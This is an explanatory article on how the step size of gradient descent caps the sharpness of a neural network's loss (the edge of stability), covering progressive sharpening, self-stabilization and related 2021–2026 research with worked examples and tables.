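# How the step size of gradient descent limits sharpness, and why volume arguments miss it

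## What are sharpness, step size and the stability threshold?

Gradient descent, the basic procedure for training neural networks, lowers a network's error on its training examples through many small corrections, each scaled by a number called the step size. When each correction uses the whole training set, the error surface tends to become more sharply curved during training, until the curvature in its most curved direction reaches about two divided by the step size. The curvature then stays near that value while the error keeps falling, unevenly. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed this for a wide range of networks and tasks in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. So the step size affects where training ends up as well as how fast it goes.

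### Loss, weights and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a photograph, the network computes an output, such as a score for "cat", from the pixels and the weights. The training set is a collection of inputs with known right answers. The training loss, L, measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, for example as the average squared error. The training data stay fixed, so L depends only on the weights w. If a network has a million weights, its possible weights form a million-dimensional space, and training is a search of that space for points where L(w) is low.

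The gradient, ∇L(w), is the list of the landscape's slopes at w, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent goes the opposite way:

new w = w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the step size, also called the learning rate. Training starts from random weights and repeats this update hundreds or thousands of times.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into its architecture, data, objective and learning rule. The step size is part of the learning rule. Changing it doesn't alter the loss landscape, so it can affect the outcome only through the path that training takes across that landscape.

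Full-batch gradient descent computes each gradient on the whole training set. In practice, almost everyone uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random sample of the examples, called a minibatch. This takes much less computation per step but adds noise to the gradient. Most of the theory below concerns the full-batch version, where the starting weights and the step size determine every later step. In the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) justifies starting with this version by the rule of thumb that one should understand simple things before complex ones.

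As η shrinks toward zero and the number of steps grows to compensate, the steps of gradient descent merge into a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys the equation dw/dt = −∇L(w). Time along this curve corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by η, so 100 steps at η = 0.01 and 50 steps at η = 0.02 both amount to one unit of time. Gradient flow is often easier to analyze than gradient descent, and many of the known theorems about which solutions training prefers are about gradient flow, as Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Because the equation has no step size in it, these theorems can't, on their own, show what a larger step size would do.

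### Curvature and sharpness

With a single weight, curvature is the second derivative of the loss, the rate at which the slope changes. It is easy to confuse with the slope itself, which is zero at the bottom of a valley no matter how tightly the valley curves.

The Hessian H is a square table of all the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. Multiplying H by a direction v usually gives a vector along a different line. If the result stays on the same line, then Hv = λv for some number λ, and v is called an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that eigenvector. The eigenvectors can always be chosen at right angles to each other, which makes them a natural set of axes for describing the loss around w.

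Sharpness, written S(w), is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. In a long, narrow valley, the loss curves little along the floor and much more across it, so sharpness is the curvature in the direction across the valley where the walls are steepest. Sharpness generally depends on the weights, so it can rise or fall during training.

Here, as in Cohen and colleagues' work, "sharpness" means only the largest eigenvalue. They do not claim that it is related to generalization, meaning performance on examples outside the training set. Other researchers use the word for several different quantities, often because they suspect such a link.

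### Where two divided by the step size comes from

Take the simplest possible valley, L(x) = ½ax², with one weight x, curvature a > 0 and its minimum at zero. The slope at x is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step multiplies the weight x by 1 − ηa, so after t steps x is (1 − ηa)^t times its starting value. It shrinks toward zero if 1 − ηa is smaller than 1 in absolute value and grows if it is larger.

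ηa is the length of the step relative to the distance from the minimum. If ηa is below 1, each step falls short and x approaches zero from one side. At ηa = 1, the step lands on the minimum. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots but lands closer to the minimum than it started, so x still converges, changing sign each time. At exactly 2, x alternates forever between two points equally far from the minimum. *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* (Beneventano, 2026) calls this a period-2 orbit. Above 2, each step lands farther from the minimum, where the slope is steeper, so the next step is longer and x grows exponentially with alternating sign.

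Gradient descent therefore converges only if ηa < 2, which means the curvature a must be below the stability threshold, 2/η. Halving the step size η doubles this threshold.

Now add a second weight. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the point with a valley whose curvatures are 20 and 1. In its simplest form this is L(x, y) = ½(20x² + y²), with sharpness 20. The two weights don't interact, so each follows the one-weight rule with its own multiplier. Here is what happens from the starting point x = 1, y = 1, where the loss is 10.5:

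| | η = 0.09 | η = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability threshold 2/η | 22.2 | 18.2 |
| Multiplier for x (curvature 20) | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Multiplier for y (curvature 1) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| x after 20 steps | 0.012 | 38.3 |
| y after 20 steps | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Loss after 20 steps | 0.013 | about 14,700 |

Gradient descent converges at η = 0.09 but diverges at η = 0.11, even though the larger step size makes slightly faster progress along y. Usually, a larger step size would speed up progress in the shallow directions, but the sharpest direction limits how large it can be.

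The same holds for a quadratic in any number of dimensions, whether or not its valleys line up with the individual weights. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, gradient descent behaves as it does in one dimension, with the eigenvalue in the role of a. A single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough for divergence. (The one escape is a starting point with no component at all along that eigenvector, which a random start has zero probability of hitting.)

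### The descent lemma and what people expected from it

Near any given w, a quadratic function approximates the loss of a neural network, even though the loss itself isn't quadratic. This function is the second-order Taylor expansion, which has the same value, slope and curvature as the loss at w. If S(w) exceeds 2/η, gradient descent would diverge on this approximation, which suggests that it should also be unstable on the real loss.

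Optimization theory has a more general result, the descent lemma, for which Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, cite references going back to 1970. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, state it as follows. If the sharpness is at most ℓ everywhere, then one step of gradient descent satisfies

L(new w) ≤ L(w) − ½η(2 − ηℓ)‖∇L(w)‖²

where ‖∇L(w)‖ is the length of the gradient. The formula is a small piece of bookkeeping. If the slope stayed constant along the step, the loss would drop by η‖∇L(w)‖². Curvature changes the slope along the way and can give back at most ½η²ℓ‖∇L(w)‖². The difference between the two is the guaranteed drop. It is positive as long as η < 2/ℓ and largest at η = 1/ℓ, which is why 1/ℓ became a popular recipe for the step size. In the valley above, with ℓ = 20, the recipe gives η = 0.05.

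Many proofs that training converges rest on this lemma. In slides for the machine learning conference ICML, Arora, Li and Panigrahi give the usual interpretation, which is that the landscape has a fixed upper limit on its sharpness and people find a small enough step size by trial and error. On this view, training works because the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) call the set of weights with S(w) ≤ 2/η the "stable region" and say that in the traditional picture, gradient descent never leaves it.

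This picture is reasonable, but the lemma proves only that the loss falls if the sharpness is low enough. It doesn't explain why the sharpness would stay low in a network, where it can change at every step, or what happens once it is too high. On a quadratic, gradient descent then diverges, but in real networks the sharpness climbs to the threshold and hovers there while training continues. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. In his talk, Cohen argues that the traditional theory reverses cause and effect, and that gradient descent converges because it keeps the curvature small.

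Sharpness matches 2/η only approximately. When Lee and Lee trained a five-layer network with full-batch gradient descent at five step sizes, the typical sharpness in this regime ranged from 0.90 to 1.62 times the threshold, and this ratio was higher for larger step sizes.

### Many solutions, and something that picks one

If only one setting of the weights fit the data, the step size would affect only whether training reached it and how fast. But modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning that they have more weights than training examples. Fitting an example exactly imposes one equation on the weights, so there are more unknowns than equations, and normally many settings fit the data. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, made this precise for networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. With n weights and d examples, the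 zero-loss settings, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. At a typical point of that surface, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues, one zero for each independent direction in which the weights can move without spoiling the fit.

The model f(x) = w₁x + w₂, trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, shows the problem. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the example perfectly, but at x = 2 the pair (1, 0) predicts 2 while the pair (0, 1) predicts 1. Gradient descent started at (0, 0) reaches one particular pair, (½, ½), because the slopes of the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² along the two weights are always equal, so both weights rise together. This is the zero-loss point closest to the start. Vardi gives the general rule that, for linear regression, gradient flow ends at the minimum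 closest to its starting point.

This is an implicit bias, a preference among equally good fits that comes from the training algorithm and not from the loss. Explicit regularization, by contrast, adds a term to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights. *Watch Your Step* (2026), a paper on the optimizer Adam, similarly defines implicit bias as an optimizer's tendency to favor solutions with certain properties even without explicit regularization. Implicit bias matters because, as Vardi notes, most of the solutions that fit an overparameterized network's training data generalize badly, yet the ones that gradient methods find tend to generalize well. One rival account attributes this good generalization mostly to volume, the share of weight space that each kind of solution takes up, and little to the details of the algorithm.

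In the previous example, the sharpness is 2 at every point, so gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches the same solution for any step size η below 1. The step size can affect which solution it reaches when the sharpness differs between solutions. For example, let f(x) = w₁w₂x, with the same training example and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The zero-loss points are now the pairs whose product is 1, and the sharpness at each is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 at (1, 1) and just over 100 at (10, 0.1). With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), but almost any small displacement from (10, 0.1) would grow.

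Yet both points compute the same function, f(x) = x. In real networks, too, many weight settings always compute the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue the ways in which weights can change without changing the function. Two examples are swapping two hidden units along with their connections, and multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit (one that passes positive inputs on unchanged and outputs zero otherwise) by a positive factor while dividing the weights out of it by the same factor. Swapping units doesn't affect the sharpness, since it only relabels the weights, but rescaling can change it a great deal, as it does between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Because sharpness depends on the weights and not just the function, a step size that rules out one weight setting may leave the same function available at another. Evidence that the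 step size limits sharpness is therefore not enough to show that it changes what the network has learned.

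## What happens to sharpness when a network is trained with full-batch gradient descent?

Cohen and colleagues established the limit on sharpness by experiment. They started with a network small enough that they could measure its sharpness repeatedly during training. It has about 657,000 weights and two hidden layers, each with 200 units that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. They trained it to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny color photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.

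One run used squared error and a step size of 2/600, which puts the stability threshold at 600. The sharpness dipped briefly and then rose until training stopped, once the network classified 99% of the images correctly. It stayed below 600 throughout, so instability did not cause this rise, which is called progressive sharpening. The update formula contains no term for sharpness, so the rise is a by-product of lowering the loss.

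They then trained the same network with η = 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and from then on they tracked the position of the weights along the sharpest direction. The position swung from side to side with growing amplitude, as it does in a quadratic valley too steep for the step size. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling, but after about 215 steps they were large enough to make it spike. The loss then came back down instead of diverging, and it continued to fall over the next several hundred steps, with many short rises along the way.

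A sweep over step sizes gave the same pattern with both squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification). The loss fell at every step until the sharpness crossed 2/η. After that, the loss fell only on average, and the sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold. It exceeded the threshold by a tiny amount with squared error and somewhat more with cross-entropy, for unknown reasons. When Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against gradient-flow time instead of the number of steps, the curves for different step sizes coincided until each reached its own threshold and leveled off. A smaller step size therefore raises the threshold without slowing the rise in sharpness per unit of time. When they cut the step size mid-run, the sharpness started climbing again.

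They also checked how badly the quadratic approximation fails at the edge of stability. At six points in training, they replaced the real loss with its second-order Taylor expansion around the current weights and continued training. When they did this before the sharpness had reached the threshold, training on the approximation stayed close to training on the real loss. When they did it afterward, training on the approximation quickly diverged, while training on the real loss kept making progress.

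### How far sharpness would rise without a threshold

The tanh network is a toy model by current standards, and such a rise in sharpness would matter less if ordinary step sizes were small enough to avoid the threshold. Cohen and colleagues tested this on three standard image networks and the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. They used the Runge-Kutta method, which follows gradient flow closely by shortening its steps as the sharpness grows. To save computation, they estimated the sharpness from a tenth of the images.

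One of the networks was a VGG, a stack of convolutional layers, with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Its sharpness rose from 6.38 to a peak of 2227.6. To stay stable along this whole path, gradient descent would need a step size below 2/2227.6, or about 0.0009. Training took 14.91 units of time, or about 16,622 steps at that step size. With η = 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps, about fifty times fewer, even though the sharpness threshold for that step size is only 12.5.

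| Network | Initial sharpness | Highest sharpness under gradient flow | Training accuracy reached | Steps needed at a stable step size | Steps needed at a larger step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalization | 6.38 | 2227.6 | 99% | 16,622 | 329 (η = 0.16) |
| VGG without it | 0.64 | 2461.8 | 37.1% | 9,876 | 355 (η = 0.16) |
| ResNet with batch normalization | 1.07 | 760.6 | 43.2% | 26,923 | 99 (η = 2.0) |

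The last two runs are incomplete because the Runge-Kutta method becomes extremely slow once the sharpness is high. Their peak sharpness values are therefore lower bounds, and the step counts give the number of steps needed to reach the same partial accuracy.

The traditional picture also fails when the step size is adjusted to the current sharpness. On the tanh network, Cohen and colleagues tried the old rule of setting η to one divided by the current sharpness at every step. The steps shrank as the sharpness rose, and training was slower than with a fixed step size of one divided by the *initial* sharpness, even though the fixed step size soon made training unstable and the loss often went up.

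### How widely the pattern holds

On the 5,000-image task, Cohen and colleagues repeated the sweep with each of the two losses on eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, which used five activation functions between them. They also found the pattern in networks with batch normalization, in a Transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained to predict words from Wikipedia text, in a small network fitted to a one-dimensional curve, and in a 20-layer linear network. The linear network's sharpness leveled off at the threshold too, but its loss fell steadily apart from one brief blip.

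In the tanh network, the top six eigenvalues all rose and then leveled off, not just the largest. With squared error, each ended up just above 2/η, so gradient descent was unstable along several directions at once. With cross-entropy, some of the smaller ones leveled off below 2/η.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had seen parts of this before. In 2018, Wu and colleagues proposed that instability could act as an implicit bias, since gradient descent can't settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. That argument only requires the final sharpness to be below 2/η, but they measured values approximately equal to 2/η. This was puzzling at the time, but it makes sense if sharpness rises until something stops it.

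In 2019, Jastrzębski and colleagues reported that in minibatch training, sharpness rises early and peaks at a lower level with larger step sizes and smaller batches. When they removed the part of each update along the sharpest direction, sharpness rose further than usual, which suggested that movement in that direction was limiting it. In 2020 they conjectured that sharpness keeps rising as long as training remains stable. When the batch is the whole training set, their stability condition requires sharpness to stay below 2/η. In effect, this predicts the edge of stability for full-batch gradient descent, but they ran no full-batch experiments, so they did not observe it.

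### Where the pattern weakens or breaks

With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually falls near the end of training. To see why, split the curvature for a single training example into two factors. One is how sharply the loss curves as the network's output changes. The other is how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights. If c is the first factor and g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, then

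H ≈ the average of c·ggᵀ over the training examples

This is the Gauss-Newton approximation. It leaves out a term that depends on the remaining errors and on the curvature of the network's output. Cohen and colleagues found that in practice the approximation's largest eigenvalue is very close to the true sharpness.

For squared error, c is constant. For cross-entropy with two classes, c = p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so c is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once the network classifies nearly everything correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up the weights of the last layer. This pushes p toward 1 and c toward zero, so the sharpness falls too.

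Cohen and colleagues tested this explanation on a network that distinguishes airplanes from automobiles. With the factor c removed, the largest eigenvalue kept rising until the end of training, even as the sharpness fell. So in this experiment, sharpness fell late in training because of the shape of the loss function, while the output's response to the weights kept growing as it does with squared error.

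In the other exceptions, sharpness still rises, but by less. It rises less in shallow networks and on small or easy datasets, where a stable step size can be quite practical. The same is true of wide networks, at least with cross-entropy. This agrees with a theoretical result that, for one way of scaling the weights, the Hessian hardly changes during training as the width goes to infinity. Cohen and colleagues saw the trend in networks between 32 and 1,024 units wide, but *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (Yoo, Song and Yun, 2025) reports experiments suggesting that it may not hold for squared error. Still, the VGG and ResNet results show that networks of practical size can sharpen enormously.

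In some networks, sharpness falls at the start of training. The drop is usually slight, but in one convolutional network with batch normalization and squared error, sharpness fell steeply and never returned to its initial value. In networks with ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero, sharpness sometimes levels off a little below 2/η. *Adversarial training*, which trains the network on inputs altered to fool it, departs further from the usual pattern. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that sharpness then rises at first but later oscillates with a downward trend.

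### Why does sharpness rise at all?

Nobody has fully explained why this happens in realistic networks. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know the reason, and Cohen and colleagues still called it "theoretically unexplained" in their later paper on central flows. Simon and colleagues included it in their 2026 list of open problems, but noted that there are proofs for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear activation functions.

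A tiny linear network shows one way sharpness can rise during training. Suppose there is a single training example, with input 1 and target 1. If the model has one weight, f(x) = wx, the output changes at the same rate as w, and the sharpness stays at 1 throughout training. If the model is instead f(x) = w₁w₂x, the output changes with w₁ at the rate w₂ and with w₂ at the rate w₁, so larger weights make it more sensitive. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), gradient flow raises both weights to 1 to fit the example. Along the way, the sharpness falls from 0.99 to 0.5 and then climbs to 2. The dip comes from the error term that the Gauss-Newton approximation omits. A target of 100 requires larger weights, so training ends at (10, 10) with a sharpness of 200.

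Yoo and colleagues turned this idea into a prediction for real data. Their model is a linear network with one unit per layer, trained with squared error. For each dataset they define a difficulty Q, which sums the squared distances that the weights of a simple linear model would have to travel in order to fit the labels. In symbols, Q = Σ dᵢ²/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the strength of the i-th independent pattern in the inputs and dᵢ is the part of the labels that depends on it. Q is large when the labels depend on patterns that are faint in the inputs. If the layers start out balanced in size and gradient flow reaches zero loss, the final sharpness is close to

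(σ₁²/N) · Q^((D−1)/D)

where N is the number of examples, D is the number of layers and σ₁ is the strength of the strongest pattern. For random sets of cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10, the formula gives these averages:

| Number of photographs | Difficulty Q | Predicted sharpness, 2 layers | Predicted sharpness, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,193 |
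| 1,000 | 44.44 | 5,243 | 16,391 |

This reproduces two of the 2021 observations, that larger datasets and deeper networks sharpen more. It also predicts, less obviously, that extra layers should reduce the final sharpness when Q is below 1. Yoo and colleagues found that the effect of depth depended on Q in this way in the wider networks they trained.

They then compared the formula with the measured sharpness over 50 random datasets at a time. The correlation was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network 2,048 units wide. It was 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network trained on pictures of digits, which is high for a formula derived without any nonlinearity. But a high correlation only means that the formula ranks the datasets well, and the predicted values were on a somewhat different scale from the measured ones. The formula also predicts only the final sharpness under gradient flow, not how sharpness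 changes during training.

Other proofs cover other special cases. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) proves that sharpness rises in two-layer linear networks if the strengths of the patterns in the data are suitably spaced. *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (2022) shows that, in models whose output is a quadratic function of the weights, sharpening is common early in training from random starting points and stronger when the initial errors are large. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) solves a class of deep linear networks exactly, but notes that the rise in sharpness it finds is a temporary effect of each pattern being learned separately and doesn't explain the slow sharpening that depends on real data.

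In some recent results, sharpness rises for quite different reasons. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026), it provably rises past 2/η because training brings some of the network's outputs closer to the boundary between the two classes, where the factor p(1 − p) is largest. This is the reverse of what makes sharpness fall late in training under cross-entropy, and it doesn't require the outputs to become more sensitive to the weights. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) finds that in minibatch training of deep linear networks, sharpness can rise because the labels are noisier in some directions than in others.

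*Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) studies networks that compress their input with an encoder and reconstruct it with a decoder. In minibatch training, the decoder's weights drift upward relative to the encoder's, and the curvature increases until the solution is about to become unstable. The paper concludes that sharpening "need not reflect continued learning of the function". The drift resembles moving from (1, 1) toward (10, 0.1) in the two-weight model, which makes the loss sharper without changing any predictions. Progressive sharpening may well be several processes, only some of which involve fitting the data.

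### Two attempts from 2026

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) tried to separate the effect of the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) from that of the network. They trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, most of which also use past gradients, at step sizes starting from one ten-millionth. Each run lasted 200,000 steps. The batches contained 4,096 images, so the gradients were slightly noisy.

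Some optimizers effectively multiply the step size by a constant. Lee and Lee corrected for this and found that the sharpness curves of all ten optimizers nearly coincided until each optimizer approached its own stability threshold. The shape of the curve differed between networks. They conclude that the rise in sharpness is a "material property" of the training problem, and that the optimizer only determines where the rise stops. This is good evidence about where to look for an explanation, but they don't derive the shape of the curve from anything about the network or the data.

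They also stress that sharpening doesn't always occur, contrary to what they say earlier work often presumes. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the 2021 claim was only that sharpness rises while it is *below* the threshold, and the runs without sharpening had step sizes so large that the sharpness settled below its initial value. They also found that sharpness falls at very low step sizes. At a step size of one ten-millionth, however, 200,000 steps of plain gradient descent add up to only 0.02 units of time, so such a run may show only the dip that many networks go through at the start of training.

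Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, approaches the problem from the other end and asks why the curvature should be drawn to 2/η in particular. The argument refines the descent lemma. In place of an upper limit on the curvature, Litman uses r, a weighted average of the curvature that a step actually meets along its own direction, and gets an exact equation for a step of length ‖d‖:

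change in loss = −(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr)

The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if it is above. Adding up the equation over a whole run, with E for the sum of all the squared step lengths, gives

average of r = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss)/E

where longer steps count for more in the average. The loss can't fall forever, since it has a lower bound. If E grows without limit and the loss never blows up, the last term shrinks to nothing and the average must approach 2/η. The sharpness at some point along each step is at least r, so the run has to pass through places where the sharpness is close to 2/η or above it. Litman trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at four step sizes for 4,000 steps, and the averages converged as predicted.

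The theorem requires the loss to be twice continuously differentiable, which rules out ReLU units unless the kink is smoothed out, but it assumes nothing about the layers, data or starting weights. Litman points out that it doesn't predict how long sharpness stays near 2/η or how the loss falls during that time.

A more serious limitation is the condition that E grows without limit. In the quadratic valley with curvatures 20 and 1, gradient descent with η = 0.09 converges, so its steps shrink to zero and E stays finite. The sharpness remains at 20, below the threshold of 22.2, and the equation still holds. The theorem also guarantees almost nothing early in training, when progressive sharpening happens and the step size is small compared with 2/S. The fall in loss is then about E/η, so the two terms on the right almost cancel and the guaranteed curvature is close to zero. Litman's result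 explains why the curvature averages 2/η, and not some other value, in a run that keeps taking sizable steps. It is still an open question why a network's sharpness rises far enough for that to happen, when a quadratic's stays constant.

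## Why does sharpness stop at the threshold instead of training diverging?

At the edge of stability, gradient descent diverges on the quadratic approximation to the loss but recovers on the real loss. Damian and colleagues found that adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, the cubic one, is enough to explain the recovery. This term creates a feedback loop they call self-stabilization, in which bouncing between the walls of a valley also pushes the weights along the valley, toward a place where the walls are less steep.

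### One more term in the expansion

Suppose the weights are partway up one wall of a valley. Let w̄ be the point below them on the valley floor, u the unit vector in the sharpest direction there, and x the distance from w̄ to the weights along u. The weights are then at w̄ + xu, and the loss is about L(w̄) + ½Sx².

The quadratic approximation treats S as a constant. In a network, S changes from place to place, so the height of the wall changes too. For weights at distance x from the floor, moving to a place where S is lower by 1 reduces the loss by ½x². The gradient therefore has a component that points toward higher sharpness:

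∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

Here ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, the direction in weight space in which sharpness rises fastest.

Calculus gives the same result. Differentiating the slope of the loss along any single weight twice along u gives the rate at which the curvature along u changes with that weight, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Taylor's formula multiplies this rate by ½x². The sharpest direction turns as the weights move, but u is already the direction of greatest curvature, so a slight turn doesn't change the curvature to first order. This argument requires the largest eigenvalue to be unique.

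Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the term xSu sends the weights back across the valley. This term changes sign whenever x does, so its effects nearly cancel over two steps. The term ½x²∇S contains x², which is never negative, so it pushes toward lower sharpness from both walls. In their paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues describe this as an implicit step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with step size ½ηx². Oscillations ten times as wide therefore push a hundred times as hard, which is why sharpness can climb slowly for a long time and then drop abruptly.

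On a true quadratic, ∇S is zero and there is no such push.

### The four stages

Damian and colleagues reduce the process to x, the displacement along the sharpest direction, and y, the sharpness at the center of the oscillation minus 2/η. In the simple version of the argument, they assume that ∇S is perpendicular to u and that the loss has no curvature in the directions of ∇L and ∇S. A cycle then has four stages.

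During *progressive sharpening*, x is tiny and each step moves the weights by −η∇L, which changes the sharpness by −η∇L·∇S. Let α = −∇L·∇S, the rate at which sharpness rises per unit of gradient-flow time when nothing opposes it. α is positive whenever following the negative gradient of the loss increases sharpness. Each step adds ηα to y.

*Blowup.* Each step multiplies x, the displacement along the sharpest direction, by 1 − ηS, as on a quadratic. Since S = 2/η + y, the multiplier is −(1 + ηy). Once y is positive, x changes sign each step and its magnitude grows exponentially.

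*Self-stabilization.* The push against ∇S lowers the sharpness by ½ηβx². Here β is the squared length of ∇S, which measures how much the sharpness falls when the weights move down its gradient. When x is large enough, the reduction exceeds the rise of ηα, and the sharpness starts to fall.

*Return to stability.* When sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillations begin to shrink. They are still wide at first, so sharpness keeps falling for a while. Once they have faded, progressive sharpening resumes.

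Together the stages give a pair of update rules:

new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(α − βx²/2)

The system has a balance point at y = 0 and |x| = √(2α/β), a width that Damian and colleagues call δ. There the sharpness is exactly 2/η, and the weights jump between two points at the same distance from the valley floor. The oscillation is just wide enough to cancel progressive sharpening. It doesn't die out, because without it the sharpness would rise again.

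### A worked example

Let η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000. The threshold is 200, sharpness rises by 1 per step without oscillation, and the balance point is |x| = 0.01. An oscillation of that size lowers the sharpness by 1 per step, while one of size 0.03 lowers it by 9.

Damian and colleagues give a loss function with three weights on which the update rules are exact. With these numbers it is

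L(x, p, q) = ½(200 + 1414p)x² − 0.0707p − q

The weight p sets the steepness of the valley, so y is 1414p. Increasing p lowers the loss slightly but makes the valley sharper. The weight q stands for everything else that the network can learn. Starting from x = 0.001 with p and q at zero, gradient descent does the following:

| Step | Sharpness at the valley's center | Size of x | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
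| 0 | 200.0 | 0.0010 | Sharpness is at the threshold |
| 10 | 209.9 | 0.0015 | Blowup |
| 20 | 219.0 | 0.0058 | Blowup |
| 24 | 220.5 | 0.0119 | Sharpness peaks |
| 31 | 194.8 | 0.0306 | Oscillation peaks |
| 37 | 169.6 | 0.0072 | Sharpness reaches its low |
| 50 | 181.5 | 0.00016 | Progressive sharpening |
| 69 | 200.5 | 0.000023 | Sharpness is back at the threshold |

The loss falls at every step up to step 26. It then rises for four steps, from −0.2285 to −0.2100, as the weights climb the walls. By step 32 it is lower than before the spike. Over the whole cycle it falls by 0.69, nearly all because q increases by 0.01 per step regardless of x and p. Similarly, a network's loss can spike repeatedly and still fall in the long run.

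To analyze the cycle, Damian and colleagues replace the size of x and the value of y with smoothly varying quantities, X and Y. In gradient-flow time, these obey dX/dt = XY and dY/dt = α − βX²/2. Let z = βX²/2α, which equals 1 at the balance point. Then the quantity

z − ln z − 1 + Y²/α

never changes, so the system travels around a closed loop. They compare it to the cycles of predators and prey in ecology. High sharpness feeds the oscillations, the oscillations eat away the sharpness, and then they starve.

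In the example, z starts at 0.01 and the conserved quantity is 0.01 + 4.605 − 1 = 3.615. Sharpness is highest and lowest when z = 1, where Y² = 361.5, so it ranges from 181 to 219. X is largest when Y = 0, which requires z − ln z = 4.615. This gives z = 6.48, or X = 0.0255.

The smooth version is a fair guide to the first cycle, but the actual steps swing wider, and their second cycle is wider still:

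| | Smooth version | Actual steps, first cycle | Actual steps, second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness | 181 | 170 | 136 |
| Highest sharpness | 219 | 220.5 | 236 |
| Largest size of x | 0.0255 | 0.0306 | 0.051 |

The first cycle ends with x about 43 times smaller than it began, whereas in the smooth version x would return to 0.001. A smaller x makes the next cycle larger because the sharpness stays above the threshold for longer, and so climbs higher, before the oscillation is wide enough to reduce it. Even in the smooth version, starting from x = 0.0001 instead of 0.001 would widen the range to between 171 and 229.

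The two update rules explain why sharpness turns around, but they don't by themselves explain why it settles near 2/η, so something in real networks must damp the cycles.

### What damps the cycles, and when the feedback fails

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, measures the size of the cycles with a quantity he calls energy. The smooth version conserves this energy. For a simple loss much like the one above, Berthier calculates that gradient descent slowly gains energy if the valley is symmetric, as in the worked example. If one wall is sufficiently steeper than the other, gradient descent loses energy and the swings die down. In his formula, an extra term ½ζx³ in the loss makes the valley asymmetric, and the energy falls when ζ² is above 2/9.

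Networks seem to lose energy consistently as long as only one eigenvalue is at the threshold. Berthier leaves open which feature of their loss functions causes this. It may be asymmetric valleys. The fuller equations of Damian and colleagues suggest another candidate, curvature along ∇S. This curvature gradually pulls the weights back after each push, so the push's effect on sharpness fades, which acts like friction on y.

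The feedback also needs something to set off the oscillation. If x were exactly zero, the weights could stay on the valley floor while sharpness rose far past 2/η. Berthier shows that a tiny but nonzero x can also be dangerous. His example includes a slight sideways slope that keeps x away from zero. When he removed it, x shrank exponentially during the stable phase, and sharpness rose well above the threshold before the oscillation had regrown. The correction was then so large that training diverged. Damian and colleagues found the process so sensitive to tiny errors at small x that they switched to higher-precision arithmetic once training became unstable.

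Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, draws a practical suggestion from this sensitivity. Edge Flow is a set of three equations: the center of the oscillation follows the average of the gradients at its two ends, the direction of the oscillation turns toward the top eigenvector, and its size grows or shrinks at the rate S − 2/η. The feedback keeps sharpness near the threshold, though no equation directly requires this. On a Vision Transformer (a Transformer for images), the equations reproduced the first loss spikes and sharpness swings of gradient descent. Marion proposes two ways to reduce such spikes in a training method based on these equations: following the center in smaller steps, and keeping the oscillation from becoming too small so that the feedback starts sooner.

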